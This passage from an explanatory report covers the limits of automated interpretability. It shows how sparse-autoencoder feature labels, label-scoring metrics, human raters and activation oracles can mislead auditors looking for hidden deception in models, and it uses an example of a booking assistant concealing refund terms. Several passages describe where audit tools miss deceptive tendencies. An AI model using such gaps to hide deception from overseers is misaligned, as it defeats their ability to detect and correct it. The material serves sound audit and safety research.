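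Meng and colleagues found labels that described a broad theme when the feature fired most strongly on a single word. One feature had the label "energetic social activities and atmospheres", but the token on which it fired most strongly was always "lively", whether the text was about a debate, a piece of music or a place. Another had the label "lasting, enduring, eternal states" and always fired most strongly on "forever". An auditor who relied on the first label would expect the feature to fire on a description of a noisy party, but it might not if the description didn't include the word "lively".

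Labels can also miss patterns in spelling. In the DECODE study, the labels for some features described the subject of the passages when the real pattern was a shared piece of a word. One of the three researchers thought people overlook such patterns more easily than patterns of meaning, so a human check may miss the same errors.

A label can also omit an exception to what its feature fires on. One of the DECODE researchers found a feature that fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state". Another feature fired only on "state". Both labels matched their features' examples, and the researcher noticed the mistake only by reading the two side by side. An auditor who used the first feature to find every word beginning with "sta" would miss one of the most common. A feature for threats or insults could have a similar exception. The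 researchers put only 18 to 57 of the 16,384 features in this category, but they looked only at pairs of features with similar directions.

### Labels that are right only for the strongest activations

An explainer that reads only the strongest examples can write a label that fits those but not weaker ones, as happened with the feature for "buffers" that also fired on Buffy. The problem predates automated labelling. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), by Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues, describes the experiment in which people gave one direction different meanings depending on the dataset. The strongest examples are a tiny part of any dataset, and those from another dataset may have something different in common. In an audit, a label written from web pages may therefore not fit the same feature in a company's customer service chats.

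Puri and colleagues measure this with purity. They sample passages from the strongest activations and from lower levels, and a language model rates whether each passage expresses the concept in the label, partly expresses it or does not. They drop the partial cases and rank the others by how strongly the feature fires. Purity is the average precision of this ranking:

$$\text{Purity} = \sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1})\,p_j$$

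In this formula, p_j is the share of the top j passages that fit the label (precision), and r_j is the share of all fitting passages that are among the top j (recall). The formula averages the precision at the rank of each passage that fits the label.

Suppose the five rated passages for the feature labelled "deceiving the user" in the booking assistant example are, from strongest to weakest, a spy lying to a guard, another spy lying to a contact, a museum page about cipher machines, a description of a spy-themed party, and a third spy telling a lie. The first, second and fifth passages fit the label, and the precision at those places is 1, 1 and 3/5. Purity is the average of these, 0.87. If the museum page and the party had come second and third, the precision at the three fitting passages would have been 1, 2/4 and 3/5, and purity would have been 0.70. If only the top two passages in the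 original order had been rated, purity would have been 1.

The model that did the rating also makes mistakes. Puri and colleagues mostly used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Its ratings matched those of the larger GPT-4o on 93% of the passages that GPT-4o rated as not fitting the label, 79% of those it rated as clearly fitting, and only 45% of the partial cases. Dropping the partial cases helps, but rater errors may account for some of the gap between 0.60 and a perfect score.

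### Several meanings under one label

Some labels correctly describe one of a feature's meanings but leave out the others. Puri and colleagues found a feature whose label named its main concept, but the feature also fired strongly on unrelated text. Another fired strongly on the word "each" but also on many unrelated words.

Puri and colleagues cared less about features with several unrelated meanings than about their labels. In their framework, such a feature can still be well described if its label mentions every meaning. Someone can therefore correct an incomplete label by adding the missing meanings, as InterpAgent does when it reports two labels for one feature. But a labelling prompt that asks for one short phrase leaves no room for a second meaning.

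SAEs reduce the problem but don't remove it. With labels written the same way, average purity was 0.69 for SAE features in one layer of Gemma 2 2B and 0.61 for ordinary neurons. Purity also varies by layer. Neurons in layer 12 had a purity of only 0.43, and when Puri and colleagues reviewed 50 of them by hand, they found that many had several meanings.

If a feature fires on both recipes and instructions for avoiding detection but is labeled "cooking", an auditor will find the second meaning only by starting from a suspicious conversation and examining every feature active in it.

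### Right about the input, wrong about the output

All the errors so far concern the text that makes a feature fire. A label may be correct about that and still be a poor guide to what the feature does. In an early 2023 study, Jing Huang and colleagues examined neurons that OpenAI had labelled with GPT-4. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) reports that they found these neurons had no causal influence on the concepts in their labels.

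To test how much a label's source matters, Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared ordinary labels, written from texts that activate the feature, with two kinds of label based on the feature's effect on the model's output. One method multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix the model uses to choose its next token, to find the tokens the feature promotes and suppresses. The other amplifies the feature on 32 random prompts and records which tokens' scores change the most. In both cases, a language model then writes a label from the list of tokens.

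They gave each label two tests:

- In the input test, a language model writes five sentences that should make the feature fire and five that should not. The label passes if the feature's average strength is higher on the first five.
- In the output test, the researchers amplify the feature while the model continues open-ended prompts such as "I think", and do the same with two random features. A judge model reads the label and the three sets of texts and picks the set that matches. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

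The input test is easy to pass, since one sentence that makes the feature fire is enough if the other sentences leave it silent. The ordinary labels still passed for only about 57% of the features from SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to and passes on. In the output test, the judge matched those labels to the right texts only about half the time.

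Ordinary labels did better than output-based ones on the input test, and output-based labels did better on the output test, often by wide margins (up to 15 to 30 points). Labels that combined both sources usually did best on both tests. Even the best combined labels scored only about 66% on the output test for residual stream features, and 45% to 50% for features from individual layers' MLPs, the blocks that contain the neurons.

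Gur-Arieh and colleagues then manually reviewed both kinds of label for 100 SAE features whose labels had passed both tests.

| Relation between the two labels | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | 41% | Both are about dramatic or suspenseful stories |
| Complementary | 23% | Political events on the input side, units of time on the output side |
| Output label more general | 23% | The input label covers a narrower idea than birdwatching, which the output label names |
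| No clear relation | 13% | Notable places or organisations on the input side, self-reflection and purpose on the output side |

Two labels for the same feature can each be incomplete but together suggest what it does. One feature fires on sentences about competition in finance and business, and amplifying it makes the model write about war. Together, these suggest that the feature promotes expressions such as "trade war" and "bidding war". An auditor who saw only the label "war" might look for violence, and one who saw only "business competition" would have no reason to expect the word "war".

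Puri and colleagues' faithfulness score measures the same gap differently. They have the model continue random texts with the feature set to several strengths, and a language model rates whether the concept in the label appears. The score is

$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{\max\left(R_{\max} - R_0,\; 0\right)}{1 - R_0}$$

where R_0 is the share of continuations that contain the concept when the feature is switched off, and R_max is the highest share at any strength. If the concept never appears with the feature off, the average of 0.17 means that it appears in 17% of continuations at the best strength. The new labels in their study, which described the input much better than the published ones, also scored 0.17. Labels based only on the tokens that a feature promotes scored higher on faithfulness than published labels in another comparison, 0.29 to 0.21, but lower on clarity.

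A low faithfulness score does not always mean that the label is wrong. Many features have little effect on the output when changed one at a time, and for ordinary neurons the average was only about 0.01. The score also ignores features that suppress a concept, because the researchers count only increases. Still, the low scores mean that we can't treat a published label as a prediction of what the model will do, and linking a name to a behaviour depends on that prediction.

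Explainers that look only at inputs also leave some features without labels. If a feature never fires on the researchers' collection of texts, they call it dead, and the explainer has no passages to read. Up to 29% of features were dead in some of the Gemma 2 SAEs that Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied. They took 1,850 dead features and wrote prompts based on the tokens that each one promotes or suppresses. These prompts made 62% of the residual stream features fire, and 9% of those from the MLP layers. Most often, the prompt that worked was just the beginning-of-text marker followed by one token. That is not much like normal use, so the result doesn't show how often these features matter in practice, but it does show that a feature can look dead because nobody has tried the right text. An auditor who skips dead features is assuming that the audited model will never receive text that makes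 them fire.

### Maybe the neurons are clean and the labels are bad

Nick Cammarata, who had the idea of using GPT-4 to label neurons at OpenAI and is now at the interpretability startup Goodfire, thinks the field has been too pessimistic. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argues that most neurons have one understandable job, and that earlier researchers missed this because of poor tools and poor explanations. OpenAI's 2023 project had found about 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model have just one main meaning, the Hindustan Times reported.

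The estimates are higher still for Qwen3-32B, a much newer open model. Each neuron has two poles, the positive and negative sides of its output, which can have different meanings. Roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls the audit preliminary but found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters.

A famous neuron in an image model fired on the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and researchers took it as proof that networks pack unrelated concepts into a single neuron. Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a pointed shape. It also fires on foxes' faces and pool tables, but not on a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

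Cammarata attributes most of the remaining oddities to neurons expanding what they detect during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think it combined two unrelated things.

In a similar case, a neuron in a large language model fired on "pr" but also on encoded web addresses, which turned out to contain "pr" words once decoded. These explanations are convincing because they could have been proved wrong, for example if the decoded addresses had contained no "pr" words.

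Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, thinks the work is important but objects that the jump from 1.7% to 90% does not compare like with like. The model, the tools and the question all changed. GPT-2 XL is a small model from 2019, and OpenAI scored its labels by simulation in 2023. The newer estimates count neurons for which Cammarata, working with modern AI tools, could find one main job, which is an easier standard to meet. The 70% figure is a fairer comparison with 1.7% because both are for GPT-2 XL. The standards still differ, though, and nobody has yet separated the effect of that difference from the effect of better tools.

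Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose and that several of its examples still look polysemantic, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. Nanda called the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

Cammarata concedes that how many neurons appear to have a single meaning depends on how weak an activation one counts and what one regards as a single thing. A neuron for the Titanic also fires weakly on stories about other voyages and on steam engines, and one for Donald Trump fires weakly on MAGA hats and on people around him. Someone who counts only strong activations will see one meaning, but counting all of them may show three or four related ones. Cammarata therefore regards the figures as a rough guide and advises against relying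 on any exact number.

The estimates are compatible with most of the evidence on bad labels because they are about neurons, not their published labels. If Cammarata is right, a neuron can have a clear meaning while its label is wrong. The Titanic neuron seemed to respond to unrelated things until a closer look showed that it was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool had missed this because it looked only at the text before each activation. The same explanation would apply to some of Meng and colleagues' 155 incoherent features if SAE features behave like neurons in this respect, but it would not help an auditor who has only the published labels.

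Nanda's other objection is more serious for audits and would hold even if every label were right about a neuron's main meaning. As the Hindustan Times reports it, people may understand some of what a neuron does, but it will be hard to guarantee that they have the complete picture. A neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. This matters most when an auditor reports that a model has no hidden tendency to deceive, because that finding depends on what the labels leave out.

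## Does a high score, or a human reader, show that a label is right?

An auditor with a million labels could keep only those with high automated scores, or ask people to check a sample. Either step would remove many bad labels, but a wrong label can pass both, depending largely on which texts the automated judge or human reader sees.

### A perfect score for the wrong label

Suppose a feature fires only on text about rabbits, but its label is "animals". A judge model reads the label and ten passages, and predicts whether the feature fires on each one. Five passages are about rabbits, and the other five are random web text, such as a tax form and a football report. The judge predicts that the feature fires on the rabbit passages and not on the others, so the label gets a perfect score.

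If we replace the random passages with five about cats and dogs, the judge says yes to all ten. Balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on firing passages (five out of five) and on silent passages (none out of five), falls to 0.5, the same as guessing. The label "rabbits" scores 1 on both tests.

Adding more random text does not solve the problem, because most text is not about animals. In a set of 10,000 passages, 10 might be about rabbits and 100 about other animals. With the label "animals", the judge marks 110 passages as matches and is right about 10 of them.

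| Score | "Animals" | "Rabbits" |
|---|---|---|
| Recall (share of firing passages that fit the label) | 1 | 1 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.995 | 1 |
| Precision (share of fitting passages that make the feature fire) | 0.09 | 1 |
| F1 | 0.17 | 1 |
| Correlation | 0.30 | 1 |

Balanced accuracy divides the 100 false alarms by the 9,990 silent passages, so it barely falls. Precision divides them by the 110 passages that fit the label, so it falls sharply. An SAE feature is silent on nearly all text, so this is normal for the labels an auditor would use.

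### Which scores can detect a bad label

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, turned this kind of example into two general tests and applied them to 18 metrics. They used neurons whose best description was known. In the Missing Labels Test, they marked a random half of the inputs that fit the description as not fitting, which imitates a label that is too narrow. In the Extra Labels Test, they doubled the number of inputs marked as fitting by adding random ones, which imitates a label that is too broad. A metric passed if, in each test, its score dropped even slightly for more than 90% of neurons.

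The five metrics that passed were Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, F1, the area under the precision-recall curve, and intersection over union (the number of inputs that both fit the label and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do either). Recall never dropped in the Extra Labels Test. Balanced accuracy dropped for only 54% of real neurons and AUROC for 59%. When a neuron fired on more than 10% of inputs, every metric except recall could detect the extra labels, so the failures came mostly from rare concepts.

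Correlation passed only when the researchers computed it on a fair sample of inputs. Many labelling projects, including OpenAI's in 2023, draw half their test passages from a neuron's strongest activations and half at random. With that sampling, correlation dropped for only 60% of real neurons in the Extra Labels Test. Oikarinen and colleagues also checked how well each metric ranked correct descriptions above wrong ones for neurons whose function they knew. Correlation scored 0.88 over the whole dataset and 0.66 on the half-and-half sample, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

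Tests on texts that a model writes from the label, such as the one Han and colleagues used to compare SAGE with Neuronpedia, have the opposite bias. They don't penalize a label for being too narrow, because they leave out texts that activate the feature but don't fit the label. Some of SAGE's gain could therefore come from labels that are narrower than the feature. The input score in DAFI is safer because it also includes near misses, which should not activate the feature.

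A feature can have a high-scoring label and still fail to activate on new passages that should activate it. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) used a language model to write such passages and measured how often they activated the feature. Eight features had label scores above 0.9 and a sensitivity of zero. For three of them, the cause may have been that the new passages began with the text that was supposed to activate the feature. Other features had label scores of 0.6 or less but activated on at least 80% of their new passages, and most of these features looked interpretable to a reader. Discarding every low-scoring label would therefore throw away some good ones.

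### Scores that do not depend on the label

A judge can sometimes score well because of how the test is laid out. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that the data for OpenAI's simulation benchmark lists each neuron's strongest passages first. A rule that ignores the label and predicts activity on the first five passages gets a correlation of 0.227 with the real activations, pooled over the benchmark, compared with 0.160 for the GPT-4 simulator's published predictions. Chen devised the rule after looking at the data, but it needs no knowledge of any neuron.

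Delphi's fuzzing test has a similar flaw. The current version always marks the same position in passages where the marks are wrong, so a judge could learn to spot wrong marks by their position and ignore the words.

Labels can still be useful despite these shortcuts. Chen cut windows from ordinary text at random points, which removed the position cue. The best rule based on position alone then scored 0.015. One scoring model reached 0.331 on 49 features with the right labels, and 0.013 when Chen shuffled the labels among the features. Shuffling is an easy control that shows how much of a score comes from the label.

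### High scores for networks that have learned nothing

A more fundamental control is to replace the language model itself. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They also trained SAEs on copies of these models with random weights, which cannot produce sensible text. They labelled 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing.

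In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. To check that the scores could fall, the researchers replaced the trained model's input for every token with fresh random noise, so that the same word had a different input each time it appeared. Those scores were close to chance.

The likely explanation is that a random network still carries information about which token it has just received. An SAE can pick this up and learn features that fire on one token or a few. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. Features became less tied to single tokens in later layers of the trained models, but not in those of the random models. This is what one would expect if the trained models were building more abstract concepts.

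So the labels for the random networks may well be right. A feature that fires on the word "lie" would deserve the label "the word 'lie'" in a trained or a random network, and the label would predict its activity well. But the high score would not show whether the model has learned anything about lying, so an auditor can't rely on it as a sign of a meaningful internal concept.

The result is weaker in the smallest Pythia models, where the random versions scored clearly lower than the trained ones. The overlap between trained and random scores grew with model size, but the largest model in the study is very small by current standards. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that scores separated trained single-layer networks from random ones. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites a related finding that dictionaries of random features can match trained SAEs on automated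 label scores.

A dictionary can also do well on the usual measures and still miss the concepts an auditor cares about. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes an experiment on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. One common type of SAE reconstructed the activations well but recovered only 3 of the features, while another type recovered 99.9%. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types tested recovered almost only the most common ones. Deception is presumably rare in most text, so a feature for it could be among those missed.

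### Harder counterexamples

The rabbit example suggests testing labels on near misses. For each of eight language models, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports scores for the labels of 100 random SAE features, tested against random passages and against near misses, the harder passages on which only a similar feature fires. The table shows the average AUROC for four of the models.

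| Model | Qwen writes, Mistral judges: random | Harder | Mistral writes, Qwen judges: random | Harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.753 | 0.677 | 0.714 | 0.672 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.812 | 0.700 | 0.791 | 0.713 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.819 | 0.675 | 0.783 | 0.691 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.833 | 0.675 | 0.777 | 0.675 |

Scores fell by 0.04 to 0.16 for all eight models when the harder passages replaced random ones, and the models' ranking changed. The labels for Gemma 2 9B scored much better than those for GPT-2, a far older and smaller model, against random passages, but the two were level against the harder ones. Gemma's advantage on the easier test came mostly from telling a topic from unrelated text, so that test could mislead someone comparing dictionaries.

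Another safeguard is to have one model write the labels and a different one judge them. If the same model does both, a vague label may score well only because the judge makes the same associations as the writer. Swapping the roles also shows how much a score depends on which model writes and which judges. For the 100 features whose removal did the most damage to GPT-2's predictions, the average score was 0.470 when Qwen wrote and Mistral judged, and 0.665 when the roles were reversed. An auditor who saw only the first result would conclude that the labels were worthless.

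In GPT-2, the Pythia models and Qwen 2.5 7B, labels for the 100 most important features scored well below labels for random features when tested against ordinary passages. This did not happen in the Llama and Gemma models. The average score over a dictionary could therefore look good even if the labels are worst for the features an auditor would look at first.

*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) deals with labels that fit many features at once. Its discrimination score compares the feature under test with its neighbours, the features that tend to fire on the same texts. The judge gets pairs of texts, one for the feature and one for a neighbour, and the score is the share of pairs in which the judge rates the label a better fit for the feature's own text. The label "animals" would score badly if the dictionary also has features for cats and dogs.

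The same work suggests correcting a label's detection score by dividing it by the number of features that share the label, which needs no extra calls to a judge. If 20 features have the label "animals", a perfect score becomes 0.05. The penalty is crude, since two features may really respond to the same thing. An auditor can also use it to see that a search for "animals" will return 20 different features.

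Even small choices in the set-up change label scores. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) found that pipeline choices account for most of the variance in these scores. The choice of text collection also determines which features researchers can score. A score of 0.8 from one pipeline is therefore hard to compare with a score of 0.7 from another.

### Checking the scores against known answers

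It is sometimes unclear why scores are low. In one small experiment in 2026, labels for 40 features of Gemma 3 27B scored close to chance on detection, fuzzing and embedding, whichever of three methods was used to write them. The fault could lie with the labels, the scores or neither. The features came from a dictionary as large as the one in which Meng and colleagues found no clear pattern for most features. If most of the features in this experiment also have no pattern, no label can predict them, and a score near chance is correct.

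Researchers can settle such questions by testing on cases where they know the right label. Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) did this in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, using synthetic images of faces with recorded attributes such as glasses and hats. They trained simple detectors for the attributes on a vision model's activations, had a language model label each detector from example images, and scored the labels with a version of detection. The generated labels got an F1 of 85.2%, compared with 88.2% for the true names of the attributes.

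This supports the scores, since the true names scored highest and the generated labels scored almost as high. It also shows a perfect label may not get a perfect score, because the detectors made mistakes. With an ordinary SAE feature, nobody has the true name for comparison, so a score of 88% could mean a perfect label for a slightly noisy feature or a slightly wrong label for a clean one.

An earlier benchmark, *FIND*, tests whole labelling systems in this way. Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues at MIT (2023) wrote more than 2,000 functions that resemble parts of a neural network, and kept a correct description of each. Some functions transform numbers or strings. Others rate how closely a word relates to a concept such as plants, or to either of two unrelated concepts, as a polysemantic neuron might. Some have a hidden exception, such as one that returns a country's capital unless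 the country is in South America.

The system under test chooses inputs to a function, reads the outputs and writes a description, without seeing how the function works. If the description is computer code, the researchers run it and compare its outputs with the function's. If it is in words, a language model reads it and picks which of three input-output pairs came from the function.

The best system in 2023 was an agent that proposed hypotheses and ran its own experiments, and it failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Models have improved a lot since, so that figure is a poor guide to today's agents, but the type of error is more likely to persist. Schwettmann and colleagues found that descriptions captured a function's overall behaviour but missed local details, such as the exception for South America. Similarly, the SAE feature for words beginning with "sta" did not activate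 on "state".

The check on worded descriptions has the same weakness as the rabbit test. The two wrong pairs come from other functions chosen at random, so a description that leaves out the exception can still pass whenever the right pair is an ordinary one like Germany and Berlin. Knowing the right answers helps only if the test includes cases where a nearly right description fails.

All automated scoring assumes that the model writing the labels is honest.

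### What human raters measure

A person can make the same mistake as the judge in the rabbit example. In most studies with human raters, researchers show people the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and ask whether the label fits. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that this measures only recall. Every careful rater who saw five passages about rabbits would agree that "animals" fits, even if the neuron responds only to rabbits.

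Testing whether the label predicts activity across all inputs is a better check, but it is expensive. The researchers estimated that testing one label on one neuron in an image model, with three raters per image, would cost about $600. Human raters can also be wrong. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk gave the wrong answer about 13% of the time, even on neurons with obvious concepts such as "lizard".

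When a concept is rare, that error rate makes most of a rater's marks false. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images show a lizard. A rater who is wrong 13% of the time will correctly mark 87 of them and wrongly mark 1,287 others. Taking the majority vote of three such raters still leaves about 460 false marks and 95 true ones.

Oikarinen and colleagues reduced the problem in two ways. They showed raters mainly the images that would affect the correlation most, which they chose with the help of an image-recognition model and then corrected for statistically. They also combined the ratings with Bayes' rule. If r of m raters say yes, each is wrong with probability η, and a share β of images have the concept, the probability that the concept is present is

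$$\frac{\beta(1-\eta)^r\eta^{m-r}}{\beta(1-\eta)^r\eta^{m-r} + (1-\beta)\,\eta^r(1-\eta)^{m-r}}$$

If raters are wrong 13% of the time (η) and the prior probability that yes is correct is 1% (β), a yes from one rater is only 6% likely to be correct. If three out of three raters say yes, the probability rises to 75%. Together, the two changes cut the cost of the planned comparison from $108,000 to $720.

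The formula assumes that raters make mistakes independently, which is reasonable for accidental clicks. A wrong but convincing label, however, misleads most raters in the same direction, so adding raters increases confidence in the wrong answer.

### People and models agree, sometimes on the wrong answer

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, a paper on a new way to train SAEs, compared people with a model on the whole labelling task. Three people each studied the passages that most strongly activated 30 features of Gemma 2 2B, wrote their own label for each feature, and predicted which of 15 new passages would activate it. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, did the same. On average, 97.3% of each person's 450 predictions matched the model's.

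The researchers take this as evidence that GPT-5-mini can stand in for people, and it is good evidence of that for this task. The people were university recruits with high-school-level English, so the study does not show how experts would compare. It also measures only agreement, and two raters can agree and both be wrong. In the same paper, GPT-5-mini's predictions were right about 92% of the time for the two types of SAE that the features came from. If that rate held for these 30 features, the model was wrong on about 8% of predictions and people disagreed with it on fewer than 3%, so people would have shared most of its mistakes.

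People and the model agreed less on which features were easy to predict. Each person's scores for the features correlated with the model's at between 0.63 and 0.86, averaging 0.74. These figures are rough because there were only 30 features. Still, a person who checks GPT-5-mini's work by repeating the same task will mostly reproduce its answers, including wrong ones, and so adds little independent evidence.

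### Five doctors and thirty features

The most favourable result for human readers comes from Doctolib, a French company that runs online booking for doctors. In *Explanations that Transfer*, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) trained SAEs on the representations that a medical search system uses to match questions with documents. A language model labelled the features. Five medical experts then read a label and a passage for each of 30 features and rated from 1 to 4 how likely the feature was to fire.

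The average of the five ratings had a correlation of 0.81 with what the features did, and an AUROC of 0.92. The experts' combined answer was right for 27 of the 30 passages. On the other three, they expected the feature not to fire, but it did.

These numbers are only for the best labels, though. The researchers drew the 30 features at random from the 60 with the highest automated scores, and their main dictionary has 3,072 features. When a language model did a similar prediction task on all the features they scored, the average correlation was 0.44 on the medical texts used for training and between 0.23 and 0.33 on other collections.

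Selecting features by score inflates the result in two ways. It removes features with no visible pattern, which account for most bad labels in other studies and on which the doctors would also have done badly. It also keeps labels that scored well by luck. The automated test used at most six passages per feature, so a label no better than guessing would get all six right one time in 64. Among 1,000 such labels, about 16 would look perfect. Testing the labels again would reveal the lucky ones only if the researchers used new passages rather than those from the automated test.

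The gap between 0.81 and 0.44 therefore doesn't measure how much better doctors are than a model. The doctors had easier features, their answer was an average of five opinions, and they were compared with a small model with 4 billion parameters. With only 30 passages, the true success rate on such features could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 97%. The study shows that when an automated score is very high, experts can usually use the label to predict the feature. It doesn't show how many labels in the dictionary are good, or how well the experts would do on near misses.

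### Domain knowledge and plausible stories

Experts can add background knowledge needed to apply a label. In one of Bouchacourt and Brison's examples, a feature labelled "kidney stones" is strongly active on a passage that calls the condition "urolithiasis". Someone who does not know the word might predict that the feature would be inactive, and then mark a correct label as wrong. A large language model would probably know the word too, so experts' advantage is greatest in specialised areas that the judge model handles poorly, or where the relevant facts are not public.

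Experts can be misled by a plausible label too. Sharing a label can make people and models agree with each other even when the label is wrong. When Bouchacourt and Brison gave three language models the same written descriptions of features, the correlation between the models' predictions was 0.49 to 0.83, depending on the pair of models and the texts. With raw example passages, it was 0.17 to 0.56. The models also predicted the features better from descriptions than from raw passages, but their predictions still agreed with each other more than with the features.

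People who choose the labels themselves have the same difficulty, as the experiment on BERT showed. A reader can avoid it only by seeing texts that could prove the label wrong, or by changing the model's activations and watching its output.

In the booking assistant example, a person who read the twenty thriller passages would probably have approved the label "deceiving the user", and five people would probably have done the same. An employee of the company might not have judged the passages any better, but could have known that the venue had changed its refund terms the week before.

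## What can a tool that describes activations in free text get wrong?

An auditor can test a feature's label on new passages, because the label describes the feature wherever it occurs. An activation explainer describes the model's state at one or a few tokens of one conversation. No other passage contains exactly that state, so the tests for labels don't carry over directly. If the auditor of the booking assistant ran such a tool on the reply about the deposit, she would get a fluent paragraph about refunds, and perhaps a sentence about the assistant hiding the new terms. That sentence would read much the same whether it reflected the activation or the tool had made it up.

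### Asking questions about an activation

The forerunner of these tools is *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024), which is also the name of the task of answering open-ended questions about activations. Nobody has a collection of activations with correct descriptions, so the researchers built a substitute. They instructed a model to behave in some way, for instance like a pirate, and recorded its activations. They then paired the activations with questions whose answers follow from the instruction, and trained a second language model to answer the questions from the activations.

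Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) widened the training in *Activation Oracles*. Their oracles also learn to answer yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive, and to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the ones whose activations they receive. The prediction task needs no labels, so it can use any text.

An oracle's prompt contains a question and a row of placeholder tokens. After the oracle's second layer, software adds one activation **v** to the internal state **p** of each placeholder, scaled to the same length:

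$$\mathbf{p}' = \mathbf{p} + \lVert\mathbf{p}\rVert\,\frac{\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}$$

The oracle then writes its answer as any language model would.

In one test, 20 copies of a small Google model had each learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. That is good evidence that the activations contain some information about the word, but an auditor who relied on the oracle's answer would be wrong about four times in five. Karvonen and colleagues did not train their oracles to express uncertainty, and they warn that an oracle will often answer even when its confidence is low.

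*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) reports that the oracles' answers were often too vague to be proven wrong, and that the oracles confidently made things up when pushed to be specific. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) trace part of this to the LatentQA training data, whose questions are often about details of a complicated instruction that the activations may not hold, so the training may reward guessing. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning in two and write questions about the second half that are hard to answer from the first half's text but might be answerable from its activations. With this data and some other changes, the score on their benchmark, where guessing scores 0, rose from 0.244 to 0.435. The new data also made the oracle's answers more specific, which made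 it easier to detect when it had made something up. Bauer and colleagues say that even the improved oracles hallucinate frequently.

They also found that oracles based on Qwen, a family of open models, tend to answer "No" to yes-or-no questions whatever the question is, which could falsely reassure an auditor. On a test for sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user), the original oracle was right half the time, the same as guessing. But the gap between the probabilities it gave "Yes" and "No" predicted the correct answer with an AUROC of 0.83, so the oracle had information that its written answers didn't show.

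A simple way to reduce errors in free-form answers is to ask the same question several times. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers and kept only cases where at least eight agreed, 94.3% of the remaining answers were right, but only 19.4% of the cases remained. Per 100 questions, the auditor gets about 18 right answers, one wrong answer, and no answer to the other 81. Checking for agreement removes guesses that change from one sample to the next, but it would not catch an oracle that misreads an activation the same way every time.

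The question can also mislead the oracle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some oracles and asked one about an assistant's answer to a request for help bypassing electronic locks. The oracle replied that a certain name was meant to be "sticky" in people's minds, which had nothing to do with the case. Rewording a question changed scores by up to 10 percentage points. A question such as "Is the model hiding something from the customer?" suggests a story that the oracle can elaborate on, which is one reason Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to unprompted descriptions.

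### From activation to text and back

Natural-language autoencoders (NLAs) take no question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train them in a loop:

1. The target model reads a text, and the researchers record its activation *h* for one token, at a middle or late layer.
2. The verbalizer, a copy of the target model, receives *h* in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes a description *z*, usually a few short paragraphs.
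3. The reconstructor, another copy that stops at the layer where *h* came from, reads only *z* and produces its own version of the activation.
4. Training adjusts both copies to bring the two activations closer together.

The quantity to minimise is the expected squared distance between them:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathrm{AV}(\cdot \mid h)}\left[\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

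The reconstructor (AR) learns by ordinary regression to predict the original activations from their descriptions. The activation verbalizer (AV), which writes the descriptions, needs reinforcement learning because it affects the reconstruction error only through the words it samples. In the open-model versions, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes it more likely to write the ones that lead to smaller errors.

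A plain copy of the target model writes nonsense at first when given an activation in place of a word, because it has never received one before. Training therefore begins with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads a text that breaks off partway and summarizes what a language model would use to predict the next words. The verbalizer learns to produce this summary from the activation of the last token, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. During the later reinforcement learning, a penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to what it was after the warm start.

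Progress is measured by the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\,\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

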